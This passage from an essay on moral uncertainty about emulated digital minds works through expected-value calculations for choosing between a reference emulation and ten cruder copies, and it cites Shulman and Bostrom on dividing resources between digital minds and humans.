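The engineers will probably be unsure which outcome is true. The obvious method is to give each one a probability and average the totals. Suppose they think there is a 25% chance that experience is unchanged, a 45% chance that it has lost detail and left a welfare of 4 per copy, a 10% chance that its quantity is 0.3, and a 20% chance that it has vanished. The average is

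0.25 × 100 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 46

which is well above 10. But this leaves out indeterminacy, which has no total to put into the sum. It also treats the outcomes as exclusive, when a copy could easily have lost detail and have a smaller quantity of what remains.

The average can also depend on the unit. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that a crude day is worth as much as the reference emulation's day or only a hundredth as much. Measured in reference days, a crude day is worth 0.505 on average, so ten of them are worth about 5 and the engineers should run the ten crude copies. Measured in crude days, the reference emulation's day is worth either 1 or 100, which averages 50.5. That is about five times as much as the ten copies' days, so the engineers should run the reference emulation instead.

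For Mira's series, the first calculation seems right, because everyone agrees that the reference emulation has normal experience and the doubts are only about the copies. The right calculation is less clear if the theories also disagree about why experience has value. On one theory, every mind might have equal value, while on another, a mind's value might depend on its size. The theories would then have no common unit of value, even for the reference emulation.

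Averages also don't show how much depends on a single fact. The ten copies are identical, so either all of them have experience or none does. If the probability that experience has vanished is 0.85, their expected total is 15, which is more than 10. But the engineers would be giving up a day they know to be good for an 85% chance of creating no welfare. Someone who only wants the highest expected total will accept this. The case against it gets stronger as the numbers grow, because if the engineers could run billions of very crude emulations, a tiny probability that these have full experience could outweigh everything else. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem about uncertainty in population ethics. Some ways of handling it imply that we should spend everything on super-efficient digital minds even if we think this is probably not the best use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom find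 it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

If the engineers can easily avoid hurting a crude copy, they should, even if it probably feels nothing. This caution helps less when they have one painkiller and must choose between the reference emulation, which is certainly in pain, and ten copies that may not be. Being cautious about the copies by treating them as fully conscious would leave the reference emulation in pain.

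Shulman and Bostrom recommend compromise when dividing resources between digital minds and humans. Giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans would be almost ideal for a total utilitarian. From an ordinary human point of view, it would be perhaps at least 90% as good as humans having everything, because advanced technology would make even that tiny share enormous. The engineers would give up more by splitting their budget, since half a day of the reference emulation is worth 5 and half a day of the ten copies is worth half as much as a full day.

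The engineers could instead go back to an earlier step in the series. Suppose each slightly simplified emulation needs a third of the resources of the reference emulation, so they can run three, and the errors are so small that the chance of the three having lost all experience is only 2%. If these emulations otherwise keep their full welfare, their expected total is 29.4, compared with 30 for ten crude copies with a 70% chance of feeling nothing. The engineers would give up 0.6 of a unit on average, and the risk of ending up with no welfare would fall from 70% to 2%.
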